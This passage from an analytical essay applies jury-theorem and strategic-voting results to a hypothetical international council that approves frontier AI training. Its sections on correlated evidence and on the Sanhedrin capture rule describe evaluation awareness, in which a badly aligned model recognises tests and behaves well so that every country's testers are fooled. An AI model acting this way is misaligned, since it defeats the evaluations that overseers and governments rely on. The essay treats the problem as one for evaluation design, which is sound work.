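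As such a jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer. But the ideal observer can be wrong. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, the best reading of the evidence may be that the person is guilty, and a thousand careful jurors will reach that conclusion more reliably than twelve. The probability that the majority is right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors cannot raise it above that limit.

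For a council, suppose that the common evidence on alignment points the right way 80% of the time, and that each government interprets it as the ideal observer would with probability 5/6. Each government is then right 70% of the time, exactly as before:

0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7.

A majority vote among fifteen governments is right 79.9% of the time, not 95%. Fifteen governments are enough to remove nearly all errors of interpretation, and adding the rest of the world would raise the majority's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If approval requires 11 votes, the council approves about 18% of unsafe proposals.

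The council also learns much less from the margin than before. At even prior odds, an eight-to-seven vote puts the probability of adequacy at 0.70, a nine-to-six vote at 0.795, and every larger majority at about 0.80. The five extra votes in a fifteen-to-nil result, compared with ten to five, only confirm what is in the report, though they may make a delegate feel far more confident.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List 2004), the published version of the paper, concludes that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt in a criminal trial, depending on how much doubt counts as reasonable. The same applies to a risk threshold. If q is 0.99 and the prior odds are even, common evidence that is wrong more than 1% of the time in each direction can't justify approval, whatever the quota.

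The ceiling is strict only when the states have no other evidence. Some private evidence, such as intelligence about a laboratory, would raise it, and so would having several shared sources. With three independent evaluations, each right 80% of the time and given equal weight, the ceiling rises from 80% to 90%. With five, it rises to 94%. Once fifteen states are reading one report, spending money on a second report will improve the council's reliability more than adding a sixteenth member.

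### Why independence and competence pull apart

In the last example, each state on the council has a competence of 0.7 when averaged over sound and misleading evidence, but the states' errors are correlated. If we hold the evidence fixed, their errors are independent, but their competence is 5/6 when the evidence is sound and falls below one half, to 1/6, when it misleads.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the theorem's assumptions of independence and competence, though logically compatible, almost never both hold in a real vote in the form the theorem requires. Votes are plausibly independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences several voters. That includes misleading evidence, such as security camera footage of a murderer who looks exactly like the innocent defendant, and nobody is competent in a case like that. Voters are plausibly competent if we average over cases with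 helpful and misleading evidence, but then their votes are correlated again.

Their revised theorem still assumes that votes are independent given their common causes, but it weakens the assumption about competence. Voters need only a *tendency to competence*, which means that any competence above one half must be at least as likely as the competence the same distance below it. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as likely as 0.3. Under these assumptions, larger groups still do better, but their reliability doesn't approach certainty. It tends towards the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

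Suppose each state judges correctly with probability 0.8 on 70% of proposals, 0.5 on 10%, and 0.2 on the remaining 20%. One state is then right 65% of the time, a majority vote among five states 72%, and a majority vote among fifteen 74.8%. No council of any size does better than 75%, so adding members beyond fifteen barely improves reliability.

An average competence above one half isn't enough for this result. If 40% of proposals are easy, with a competence of 0.95, and 60% are slightly misleading, with a competence of 0.45, a single state is right 65% of the time. But a majority of fifteen is right only about 61% of the time, and a very large council only 40%, because it gets every easy proposal right and every misleading one wrong. Alignment could plausibly be like this if crude faults are obvious to everyone while subtle ones make a system look slightly safer than it is. A tendency to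 competence would then be false, and adding states would make the council less reliable.

### Following a leader

Some correlation comes from deference. In a model that Dietrich and Spiekermann credit to Boland and colleagues, there is an opinion leader whom each other voter follows with some probability, and otherwise voters use their own judgement. If all of them have competence p, a very large majority still approaches certainty provided that the probability of following is below

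1 − 1/(2p).

The limit on deference comes from the case in which the leader is wrong. Only voters who ignore the leader can then be right, and a proportion p of them are. If each voter follows the leader with probability π, the share of correct votes is (1 − π)p, which must exceed one half for the majority to be right. The limit on π is 28.6% at p = 0.7, 16.7% at p = 0.6 and 9.1% at p = 0.55, so a council of less competent states can tolerate less deference. Above the limit, a large council errs whenever its leader does, and its majority is no more reliable than the leader alone.

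With only fifteen states, the majority's reliability does not drop suddenly at the bound. In the table, one state is the leader, the other fourteen each follow it with the probability shown, and every state has a competence of 0.7 before anyone defers. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that the correlation between two followers is π² if the leader and the followers are equally competent, and the second column uses this result.

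| Probability of following | Correlation between followers | Majority is right | False approvals, quota of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 0.07% |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 84% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 72% | 13% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 30% |

If members follow a shared expert a quarter of the time, they are below Boland's limit, so an enormous council would be almost infallible. But a council of fifteen still makes more than three times as many errors as an independent one, and its false approvals under the 11-vote quota rise nearly thirtyfold. Even a correlation as low as 0.06 is therefore harmful for a body that relies on a high quota to prevent rare disasters.

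Karge's translation is useful because deference is difficult to observe, while correlation can be estimated from a record of errors. The translation doesn't hold if the leader is more competent than the followers, as a state with a large AI safety institute might be, because following could then improve the result. Suppose that a leading state has a competence of 0.9 and fourteen others have 0.6. If all of them vote independently, the majority is right 83% of the time, and if all fourteen follow the leader, it is right 90% of the time. The council's vote would then only repeat one government's assessment, so its reliability would depend on that government's honesty.

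### When agreement should worry the council

In the cases so far, a larger majority is never evidence against adequacy. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* describes a case in which the last vote needed for unanimity weakens the evidence. The Sanhedrin, the capital court of Talmudic law, sat in benches of 23 or 71 judges. It needed a bare majority to acquit and a majority of two to convict, but if every judge voted to convict, the defendant went free.

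Dewan explains the rule as protection against capture, for instance by a ruler who wants a conviction. With probability λ, an outside power controls the bench, which then convicts unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty. Otherwise the judges vote on independent signals. A single vote for acquittal shows that the bench is free, and in that case all the other votes count as evidence. A unanimous conviction could come from either kind of bench. How much it favours guilt over innocence is the ratio

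[(1 − λ)pⁿ + λ] / [(1 − λ)(1 − p)ⁿ + λ].

For our council, with approval in place of conviction and p at 0.7, the ratio is sensitive to λ. When alignment is adequate, fifteen honest states all vote yes only 0.5% of the time, so even rare capture accounts for a large share of unanimous votes. If λ is 1%, a fifteen-to-nil vote leaves the probability of adequacy at about 60%, lower than the 70% after an eight-to-seven vote. A fourteen-to-one vote still gives odds of about 60,000 to 1 in favour of adequacy. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence than a fourteen-to-one vote whenever λ exceeds roughly one in sixteen million.

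These figures assume that capture always delivers every vote. A real power might control eleven states and leave four alone, and then a fourteen-to-one vote would prove much less. The figures also depend on the captured votes having nothing to do with the truth. Dewan notes that an ordinary cascade, in which later voters copy earlier ones, doesn't meet this condition, because the earliest votes reflected real signals and so the consensus still carries some information. Shared evidence that is right more often than wrong doesn't meet it either, so it makes a unanimous vote less impressive but does not reverse its meaning.

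A test that every system passes is closer to capture. The most serious example is *evaluation awareness*, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason. A badly aligned model that did this consistently would mislead every country's testers, even if they worked separately and never shared their findings, so all fifteen sets of results would contain the same error.

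Suppose an inadequately aligned system has a 5% chance of recognising all the tests and producing a "safe" signal in every country. The chance of approving such a system is then at least 5% under any quota, and adding a sixteenth country that runs the same kind of test does not lower that minimum. With even prior odds and a quota of 11, approval means a 91% probability of adequacy, whereas a council that ignored this kind of deception would have calculated 99.9%. To reach 99%, the council would need to know that the deception succeeds less than about 0.5% of the time.

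In this example, a unanimous "safe" result should make the council more suspicious. Because the tests are noisy, a well-aligned system produces fifteen "safe" signals only 0.5% of the time, whereas a badly aligned one does so 5% of the time. A unanimous result therefore lowers the probability that the system is adequate from 50% to about 9%. If better tests let each state correctly clear a well-aligned system 95% of the time, fifteen "safe" signals would be common for such systems, and the probability would rise to 90%. So the council has to know how often a well-aligned system would produce a unanimous result before it can interpret one.

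It would be better for a unanimous approval to trigger a further check by people who had no part in the original assessments than for the council to refuse it outright, as the Sanhedrin's rule would require. In Dewan's model, that rule deters capture only if the trouble of staging a dissent outweighs the value of the verdict. Allied governments could stage one easily, since their leader could ask one ally to vote no. The council could more easily borrow the Sanhedrin's custom of having the most junior judges vote first, which gives them no senior opinion to defer to.

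### What can be said for a dependent majority

A correlated council can still be better than a single government. In the examples with p = 0.7, the three blocs are right 78% of the time, the readers of common evidence 80%, and even the council that defers to its leader half the time 72%. Jaksland (2022), in *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, similarly finds that in philosophical disagreements a group is more likely to be right than its average member, even with the worst possible pattern of dependence, if dependence is moderate and the members are fairly competent. This is a good reason to prefer a council to one randomly chosen government, but a council that approves training at a risk threshold of 0.99 has to make a much stronger claim.

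Sharing can also raise competence by enough to outweigh the loss of independence. If fifteen states each run a cheap test that is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time. They do better if they pay for one thorough evaluation that is right 90% of the time and all follow it. But if their own tests are right 70% of the time, the independent majority is right 95% of the time, and a single shared evaluation would have to beat that. States can also run separate tests and then exchange the raw results, rather than replace fifteen tests with one. This keeps all the evidence and lets them correct each other's mistakes, though their votes afterwards will be highly correlated.

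Dietrich and Spiekermann don't regard deliberation as a threat to a majority's reliability. Members become more alike because they end up with the same information, but each then draws on a wider range of sources. After deliberation, the number of yes votes is a poor measure of the evidence, and the council should look at how many separate sources support the conclusion.

Several theorems show that large groups can still be reliable when their members' votes are somewhat correlated. According to Kaniovski, Ladha's condition is an upper limit on the average correlation between jurors, and other models also preserve the jury theorem when correlation is low, each with its own limit. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends this to many voting rules. A suitable rule finds the right answer in a very large group if the average covariance between voters becomes small as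 the group grows and some other mild conditions hold. Pivato shows that the covariance can shrink in this way in a social network that is not too densely connected, and that it still does after deliberation if no individual is too influential.

The three-bloc council would satisfy Pivato's condition if it grew by adding blocs, but not if its existing blocs grew. Adding 27 blocs of five, for a total of 150 states, would lower the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.03 and give thirty effective votes. Expanding the three existing blocs to fifty states each would raise the correlation to 0.33 and leave three effective votes. The second kind of growth is more likely for AI, because a new member will usually rely on an existing source of evidence instead of creating another. The theorem is also about very large groups, so it has little bearing on fifteen governments, whatever their correlation.

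Giving votes to groups instead of individual states may help a small council more. Pivato cites an argument by Owen that, if voters are correlated within subgroups, an indirect vote can be more reliable than a direct one. Suppose there are three independent assessments, each 70% likely to be right, and nine states follow the first while three follow each of the others. In a direct majority vote, the nine always win, so the council is right 70% of the time. If each of the three groups has one vote, it is right 78% of the time. The larger states would probably object to such a rule, and any state could try to gain influence by claiming that its assessment was independent. Even without changing the voting rule, the Director-General could easily report the tally by source of evidence as well as by country.

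### Estimating and reducing the correlation

To estimate r, a designer needs to know how often states are wrong together, which requires questions with known answers. Counting how often they vote alike doesn't work. Two states with a competence of 0.9 and independent errors would still agree 82% of the time, because both are usually right.

One way to get these is to have the national teams assess models in which a separate group has deliberately planted faults, mixed with models that have none. Each team submits its verdict before seeing the others'. If fifteen teams have a competence of 0.7 and err independently, the number of correct verdicts will vary from model to model with a standard deviation of 1.8. If they behave like three blocs of five, it will be 4.0. From the observed variance V, the designer can calculate

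r = [V / (np(1 − p)) − 1] / (n − 1).

If V is 8, for example, r is 0.11 and fifteen states are worth about six votes. This assumes the test models are similarly difficult. If some are much harder than others, r will be higher, but this isn't really a flaw, because hard cases are one reason everyone errs together. The more serious limitation is that planted faults may not resemble those that arise in training. A team can learn to find every fault its colleagues think of planting, and all the teams can still miss the same unplanned one. The estimate is therefore better for detecting dependence than for ruling it out.

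A simpler check is to trace each assessment to its sources. Every government would list the model version its experts examined, the tests they ran, the developer documents they relied on, and the laboratories where they had worked. If eleven of fifteen lists lead back to one evaluation report, the council should treat those eleven assessments as close to one signal until someone shows that they contain more. The council couldn't calculate r exactly from these lists, but it could have used them to identify the three blocs before the vote.

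To reduce the correlation, the designer should add separate sources of evidence before adding states. Three teams could each receive direct access to the model, design tests without seeing each other's, and write their reports before they meet. If each team is right 80% of the time about both adequate and inadequate systems, and their errors are independent, all three will clear an inadequate system only 0.8% of the time. But they will also fail to agree on clearing an adequate one 49% of the time, so the council would still have to decide how much delay it can accept.

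Separate teams can all make the same error if they use the same method. Three teams that only observe a model's behaviour in tests can all be fooled by a model that recognises tests, and the 5% risk of a common error from the earlier example would far exceed the 0.8%. At least one team should therefore look for a different kind of evidence, for instance in the model's internal workings, its training records or its behaviour in ordinary use. If that team caught four in five of the models that fooled the behavioural tests, the 5% would fall to 1%. Even if its method were less accurate than the others on average, that method could be worth more to the council than a fourth behavioural test.

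## Why states with the same aim may vote against their own evidence

The calculations so far assume that each state votes according to its signal. But even if every government on the council wants only the right answer, shares the same risk threshold and has no national advantage at stake, some may still have good reason to vote against their own evidence.

### What a deciding vote reveals

Suppose three states have a competence of 0.7, even prior odds, independent errors and a threshold of 0.6, and the treaty requires all three to vote yes. One state receives an "unsafe" signal. On that evidence alone, it puts the probability of adequacy at 30%, so its sincere vote is no.

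But if either of the other two votes no, the proposal fails whatever this state does. Its vote is pivotal only when both of the others vote yes, which means they both hold "safe" signals if they are following their signals. With two "safe" signals and one "unsafe" signal, the probability of adequacy is 70%, above the threshold. The state would therefore prefer approval in the only case where its vote matters, so it should vote yes.

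The state can reason this way without seeing the other votes. It can vote as though it were pivotal, because otherwise its vote doesn't change the result. The same reasoning can lead a state to vote no despite a "safe" signal. If a single yes vote were enough for approval, a state with a "safe" signal would be pivotal only when the other two had "unsafe" signals, so it should vote no.

Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) found in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that sincere voting by everyone is generally not a *Nash equilibrium*, even when all the voters want the same thing. In a Nash equilibrium, no voter can do better by changing strategy alone. Most of the standard proofs of Condorcet's theorem had assumed sincere voting.

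### Twelve voters and three quotas

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, worked out what happens when every juror reasons like this. When their model is applied to the council, "convict" becomes "approve scale-up" and "guilty" becomes "adequate", so convicting an innocent person is a false approval. Their example has twelve voters with a competence of 0.8, even prior odds and a threshold of 0.9. The last column of the table follows from their model.

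| Yes votes needed, out of 12 | False approvals | False refusals | How often a state with an "unsafe" signal votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.4% | 1.9% | Never |
| 8 | 0.11% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 12 | 0.69% | 65.4% | 58% |

Unanimity produces more false approvals than either of the lower quotas, even though it is supposed to prevent them. It also blocks about two-thirds of the safe proposals, more than a quota of seven does.

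When approval requires unanimity, the vote of a state with an "unsafe" signal decides the outcome only if the other eleven all vote yes. If those eleven were following their signals, the evidence would be eleven "safe" signals against one "unsafe", which gives odds of about a million to one in favour of adequacy, so the state should vote yes. But every state with an "unsafe" signal can reason this way, and if they all vote yes, a yes vote no longer indicates which signal the voter received. Each of them would then do better to trust its own signal and vote no.

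The equilibrium lies between these extremes. Let σ be the probability that a state with an "unsafe" signal votes yes, and suppose that states with "safe" signals always do. A state then votes yes with probability a = p + (1 − p)σ if alignment is adequate, and b = (1 − p) + pσ if it is not. A state with an "unsafe" signal is willing to vote either way only if eleven yes votes from the others, combined with its own signal, bring the odds exactly to the threshold:

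(a / b)¹¹ × (1 − p) / p = q / (1 − q).

With p at 0.8 and q at 0.9, the eleven yes votes together must be 36 times as likely if the system is adequate as if it is inadequate. That makes a/b about 1.385 and σ, the probability that a state votes yes against its own evidence, about 0.58. Each state then votes yes on an inadequate system with probability 0.66, and all twelve do so 0.69% of the time.

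A unanimous vote from these strategic states gives odds of only about 50 to one, or a 98% probability of adequacy. Twelve "safe" signals would give odds of nearly 17 million to one, so anyone who read the vote as twelve honest signals would be far too confident.

The quota formula correctly gives seven for this example. Its right-hand side is ln 9 / ln 4, or 1.58, so yes votes must outnumber no votes by at least two. A seven-to-five vote puts the probability of adequacy at 94%, and a six-to-six vote leaves it at 50%. A state is pivotal when six of the other eleven vote yes. Its own signal then decides whether the evidence is above or below the threshold, so it has no reason to vote against that signal.

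In this example, pivotal reasoning makes votes more informative. A sincere state with this competence and threshold votes no whatever its signal, so twelve such states would reject every proposal. When the quota is seven, a state that considers what would be true if its vote decided the outcome has a reason to follow its signal.

### Why a larger council does not help

Adding members to a council that requires unanimity makes both errors slightly more common. The new members bring new evidence, but in equilibrium the other states' yes votes must together favour adequacy by exactly 36 to 1, however many of them there are. With more states, each yes vote must therefore be weaker evidence, so states with "unsafe" signals vote yes more often. As the council grows without limit, false approvals rise from 0.69% to 0.84% and false refusals from 65% to 70%.

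Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that if the quota is a fixed share of the votes below 100%, the probabilities of both errors fall towards zero as the group grows, even though some voters still vote against their signals.

Oddly, a government with an "unsafe" signal in their model in effect tosses a weighted coin. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, remove the coin toss by letting evidence vary in strength. Each voter votes to convict if the evidence is stronger than a cut-off. Under unanimity, a state whose tests were mildly worrying might therefore vote yes, while one with alarming results would vote no. Duggan and Martinelli still find that as the group grows, the probability of a mistake approaches zero for every fixed share of votes required except unanimity, where it stays above some positive minimum. The weakness of unanimity therefore doesn't come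 from reducing each state's evidence to "safe" or "unsafe".

### Only the right quota makes informative voting rational

The link between the quota and informative voting holds generally. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) studies groups whose members want the same thing but may differ in ability. The groups use *qualified majority rules*, which count all votes equally and approve a proposal once the votes for it reach a quota. If informative voting is rational under such a rule, then no other quota would give better results if everyone followed their signals.

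If voters with "safe" signals are right to vote yes when their votes are pivotal, approval must be the better decision when the number of "safe" signals equals the quota. If voters with "unsafe" signals are right to vote no when their votes are pivotal, refusal must be better when there is one "safe" signal fewer. A quota that meets both conditions is optimal.

Conversely, when all members are equally competent, the best quota always makes informative voting rational. The council of fifteen with a competence of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.99 should therefore need eleven votes. The next table compares that quota with simple majority and unanimity, first for states that follow their signals and then for states in a strategic equilibrium like the one above.

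| Quota, out of 15 | False approvals and refusals if all follow their signals | False approvals and refusals in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% and 5% | 0.13% and 81% |
| 11 | 0.07% and 48% | 0.07% and 48% |
| 15 | About 1 in 70 million, and 99.5% | 0.01% and 96% |

The first row matters most for the draft treaty, whose Executive Council decides by simple majority. A state with a "safe" signal casts the deciding vote when the other fourteen are split evenly, and a margin of one signal makes the probability of adequate safety only 70%. States that want 99% should therefore often vote no even with a "safe" signal, and in equilibrium they vote yes on such a signal only 56% of the time. False approvals are then far rarer than if every state followed its signal, but the council also refuses four in five safe proposals. Both errors would be rarer with a quota of eleven.

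The last row qualifies the twelve-voter example. For this council, unanimity produces fewer false approvals than a quota of eleven, because the threshold is higher and the signals are weaker. But under unanimity the council refuses 96% of safe proposals, so even if it considers a false approval 99 times as bad as a false refusal, it is still better off requiring eleven votes.

Unanimity works better on the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose. Suppose both governments have a competence of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.99. If one government votes yes and the other's signal is "unsafe", the two signals cancel and the probability of adequacy is 50%, so neither government has a reason to vote yes against its own evidence. If both signals are "safe", the probability is 99.7%, and both should vote yes. But at a competence of 0.7, two "safe" signals leave the probability below the threshold,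 so both governments should always vote no.

### When some states know less

Informative voting is harder to secure when members differ in competence, because even the best quota may then fail to make it rational. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show this with a committee of two, in which one member, the expert, is always right and the other nearly always. One answer is slightly more likely at the outset and wins ties. The less competent member should always vote for the less likely answer, whatever the evidence, because this lets the expert decide every case. If the expert also votes for the less likely answer, it wins, and if the expert votes against it, the more likely answer wins the tie.

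They also prove that, whenever informative voting is irrational under a qualified majority rule, at least one of the least competent members could improve the result by departing from it. On the council, these members would probably be governments without their own testing programmes. If the council instead weighted votes optimally and set the optimal quota for the weighted total, every state could rationally follow its signal. Informative voting can also be rational with equal votes. Under simple majority, it is rational even when members differ in ability, provided that both answers are equally likely, both errors are equally bad and each member is equally accurate in both directions. For a council deciding on frontier training, the two errors are far from equally bad.

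A group of states can sometimes decide correctly more often if two of them change their votes together. In Shapley and Grofman's group of five, with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time. Suppose two of the weaker members agree that one will always vote yes and the other always no. Their votes cancel, the remaining three decide, and the majority is now right 91.8% of the time. Opposing members of parliament make a similar arrangement, called pairing, when both want to miss a vote. If two states did this on an AI council, an outsider would probably think the one that always voted yes was reckless or had been bribed.

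### McLennan's reply

Even so, a council that votes strategically need not do worse than one that votes honestly. Andrew McLennan replied to the pessimistic reading in 1998 with a simple argument. If the members vote in the way that gives the best expected result under a given rule, no member can improve on it by voting differently, because they all want the same thing and any improvement would be a gain for the whole group. The best way of voting is therefore an equilibrium, and it is at least as good as sincere voting. Duggan and Martinelli report that McLennan proved this for the case in which all voters follow the same strategy.

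The twelve-voter example supports his argument. With a threshold of 0.9, a false approval is as bad as nine false refusals. If all twelve states followed their signals under unanimity, they would refuse 93% of safe proposals, and the expected loss per vote would be 0.47 false refusals. In the strategic equilibrium it is 0.36. The states vote against their evidence because the treaty requires too many votes, and doing so avoids part of the loss the rule would otherwise cause.

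But they recover only part of it. With a quota of seven, the expected loss is 0.03. McLennan's theorem compares ways of voting under one rule, so it doesn't show that a bad rule can work as well as a better one. Treaty drafters gain much more from setting a quota close to the right one than from hoping that governments will compensate for a poor choice.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the council will reach its best equilibrium. Duggan and Martinelli point out that there are always equilibria in which nobody responds to the evidence. If every other state always votes no and the quota is at least two, a state cannot change the result, so it has no reason to vote yes. A council could stay in this position for years, and its members could not tell from the votes whether alignment had improved.

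States with no evidence may make it rational for the others to vote according to theirs. *Sincere voting in large elections* (Acharya and Meirowitz, 2017) adds voters whose information favours neither answer, and finds that this reverses Austen-Smith and Banks's conclusion for large electorates. A similar effect is possible even among fifteen states. Suppose six of them have no useful signal and always vote no, and the other nine each have a competence of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.99, the best quota for the nine informed states is eight yes votes, which is also a simple majority of the full council. The nine can then rationally follow their signals. This requires the right number of uninformed states, all willing to vote no every time.

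### What happened in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Some groups needed a majority to convict and others needed unanimity, and some could deliberate before voting. Each subject saw a private clue that was right 70% of the time, and everyone in a group earned more if the group decided correctly.

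When conviction required a unanimous vote and subjects could not deliberate, those whose clue pointed to innocence still voted to convict about 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts 31% and 65%. So people do vote against their own evidence when the voting rule gives them a reason to, and they do it more in larger groups, though the increase was smaller than the model predicts.

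The group decisions were further from the prediction. The theory predicted that groups of six would convict more innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, but in the experiment they convicted fewer. The gap between the observed 48% and the predicted 65% explains much of this, because a wrong conviction under unanimity needs six wrong votes. If everyone with a "guilty" clue voted to convict, a group of six would convict an innocent defendant 19% of the time at the predicted rate, but only about 7% of the time at the observed rate.

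Mistakes also matter, because one mistaken vote to acquit is enough to block a unanimous conviction, whereas a majority can usually still convict. Guarnaschelli and her colleagues could account for both the individual votes and the group results with a *quantal response equilibrium*, a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, more often when a mistake does them little harm.

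The experiment suggests that requiring unanimity on a safety council would be less dangerous than the theory predicts, but no less obstructive. A delegation that votes no by mistake or out of ordinary caution blocks approval even if the system is safe. Governments would also face much higher stakes than the subjects did and could take months to work out their best vote.

### Would governments reason this way?

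McMurray (2017) notes that much of the literature treats attention to pivotal cases, even rare ones, as a mark of rational voting. It is fair to object that few voters think like this. Many people want their vote to match what they believe, and in a large electorate even a slight preference for this is enough to make them vote honestly, because one vote is so unlikely to decide the result. If 10,001 voters with a competence of 0.7 follow their signals, the chance that a given vote breaks a tie is less than one in 10^300.

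The objection is much weaker for a council of fifteen. If the others follow their signals under simple majority, each state is pivotal about 6% of the time. Suppose a state has a "safe" signal and a threshold of 0.99. When it is pivotal, a yes vote has a 30% chance of producing a false approval, and a no vote has a 70% chance of producing a false refusal. Since a false approval is 99 times as bad, voting no avoids, on average, harm equal to about 1.8 false refusals per vote. The government would vote yes anyway only if it valued a truthful vote more than preventing a false refusal, which is hard to believe of any government.

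The objection has more force under unanimity. The vote of a state with an "unsafe" signal then changes the outcome only if the other fourteen all vote yes, which is rare when they follow their signals. Voting yes against its evidence would spare the state only about 0.2% of the loss from a false refusal. A government could easily care more than that about its reputation, or about having to explain to its parliament why it overruled its own scientists. If all fifteen felt the same way, the council would approve almost no unsafe proposals, but it would also refuse nearly every safe one.

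States would also have less reason to defer to each other's votes if they all relied on the same evidence. In the earlier example of a single report that is right 80% of the time, even fourteen yes votes leave the probability of adequacy at about 80%. A state with a threshold of 0.99 should therefore not overrule an "unsafe" signal because of those votes, and it should vote no even if its own signal is "safe".

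Whether a vote is truthful depends on how the question is worded. A state with a "safe" signal can vote no on raising the training limit without saying anything false, because it may honestly doubt that its evidence is sufficient. But the same vote is a lie if the question is whether the state's own evidence makes loss of control less likely than the agreed starting estimate. The second wording would give a government that dislikes lying a reason to vote in line with its evidence, but under simple majority the 1.8 false refusals would still outweigh that reason. The council should therefore change both the question and the quota. With a quota of eleven, a state that wants only the right answer can tell the truth without making that answer less likely.

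## How national advantage turns a safety vote into bargaining

So far all fifteen states have wanted only the right answer. Real governments would also think about markets, armies and rivals. Some would then vote the same way whatever their evidence, so the council would have fewer signals than members.

### How advantage moves the risk threshold

Let B be what a state gains if the council approves scale-up and alignment is adequate, and L what it loses if the council approves and alignment is inadequate. Let a be the state's national advantage, which may be negative. Refusal counts as zero. If the state thinks alignment is adequate with probability x, approval is worth

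x(B + a) + (1 − x)(a − L),

which is positive when

x > (L − a) / (L + B).

With B = 1 and L = 9, a neutral state (a = 0) has the familiar threshold of 0.9. If approval gives the state an advantage of 7, the threshold falls to 0.2. If approval puts it at a disadvantage of 2 (a = −2), the threshold rises to 1.1, so the state would refuse even if it were certain that alignment was adequate.

At even prior odds and a competence of 0.7, a signal moves a state's estimate to either 0.7 or 0.3. A state with an advantage of 7 votes yes on either signal because both estimates are above its threshold of 0.2. A state that loses 2 votes no on either signal because both are below its threshold of 1.1. The right quota gives a neutral state a reason to follow its signal, but that quota doesn't suit states with other interests. Fifteen neutral states with these payoffs would want a quota of nine, while fifteen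 states with an advantage of 7 would want a quota of seven.

Better tests could change the vote of a state with an advantage of 7. If its competence were above 0.8, an "unsafe" signal would lower its estimate to below 0.2, and it would vote no. No test could win over the state that loses 2, because its objection isn't about safety.

Fear of catastrophe has a similarly one-sided effect. If L is 999 instead of 9, an advantage of 7 lowers the threshold only from 0.999 to 0.992, so the state's interest in the race hardly matters. But any state that loses more than B from approval, such as one that loses 2, still has a threshold above 1. If every government on the council took extinction seriously, few would be determined to approve, but as many as before might be determined to refuse.

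The formula also assumes that a state keeps its advantage when alignment fails. That is reasonable if failure means a serious accident, but extinction would wipe out the advantage too. In that case, the threshold for a state that gains from approval becomes L/(L + B + a). With an advantage of 7, the threshold is 0.53 instead of 0.2, and at a competence of 0.7 the state would follow its signal after all. How much national advantage distorts a vote therefore depends partly on what kind of failure governments have in mind.

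### What committed votes do to the result

Suppose five of the fifteen states always vote yes, four always vote no, and six follow their signals with a competence of 0.7. Under simple majority, the five committed supporters need three more votes. When alignment is inadequate, the council still approves the proposal if at least three of the six signals wrongly indicate "safe", which happens about 26% of the time. If every state followed its signal, the council would approve 5% of unsafe proposals.

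With a quota of 11, the five supporters need the votes of all six other members. The council then approves only 0.07% of unsafe proposals, but it also approves only 12% of safe ones. The table lists false approvals first and false refusals second, and shows how much both depend on a few committed votes.

| Members of the council | Quota of 8 | Quota of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 follow their signals | 5% and 5% | 0.07% and 48% |
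| 5 always yes, 4 always no, 6 follow signals | 26% and 7% | 0.07% and 88% |
| 4 always yes, 5 always no, 6 follow signals | 7% and 26% | 0% and 100% |
| 7 always yes, 2 always no, 6 follow signals | 88% and 0.07% | 7% and 26% |

If one committed supporter becomes a committed opponent, no proposal can reach a quota of 11 votes, however good the evidence. If two committed opponents become supporters instead, false approvals at that quota rise about a hundredfold.

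A designer who knew which states were committed to voting yes could correct for them by adding their number to the quota the other states would need on their own. If six other states each have a competence of 0.7, all six must have "safe" signals to meet a threshold of 0.99. With five committed supporters the quota is 11, which happens to be the same as for fifteen honest states. With seven it would be 13. But governments don't announce that they will vote yes regardless of the evidence, and the committed states may differ from one proposal to the next.

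Committed states also change what the margin means. An eight-to-seven vote normally favours adequacy by one signal. With five committed supporters and four committed opponents, it means that three of the six remaining states had "safe" signals and three had "unsafe" ones, so the probability of adequacy is still 50%. Voting records are not enough to identify the committed states, because a very cautious government may refuse as often as a self-interested one.

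### Which governments would lean which way

The country with the leading AI companies has the most obvious reason to want approval, and Trump's objection to international rules is consistent with this. But that country may also want delay. A limit that binds everyone can preserve its lead, which Finke assumes is seven months, whereas a higher limit lets its rival train larger models too. The sign of a depends on whether the leading country expects approval to widen the gap or close it.

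A close rival's vote would also depend on its competitive position. It would want approval if it had the chips to train at the new limit and hoped to catch up. If only the leader had enough chips, approval would let the leader extend its lead, so the rival might vote no even if its own scientists considered the system safe. The rival could therefore change its vote after building a few data centres, without learning anything new about alignment.

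A country that imports AI would share in the medicines and cheaper services, which are part of B, but not in most of the profits. It would also become more dependent on foreign suppliers. Its national advantage is probably closer to zero than the leader's, so if it has competent testers, its vote may be better evidence about safety.

A state with no AI industry and little use for the technology gains less even if everything goes well. Suppose its B is only 0.1 and its L is still 9. Its threshold is then 0.99 before we consider national advantage. If it earns much of its income from work that AI could replace, its a is negative and it may never approve. Importers and states without an industry could easily fill the ten elected seats and so hold most of the votes.

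Public statements are weak evidence about whether a government's position on AI safety reflects honest judgement or national interest. Carney may have warned about the lack of global governance because he was worried about loss of control, but a government that expected to depend on other countries' models would also have a reason to give that warning.

### When interested votes still carry information

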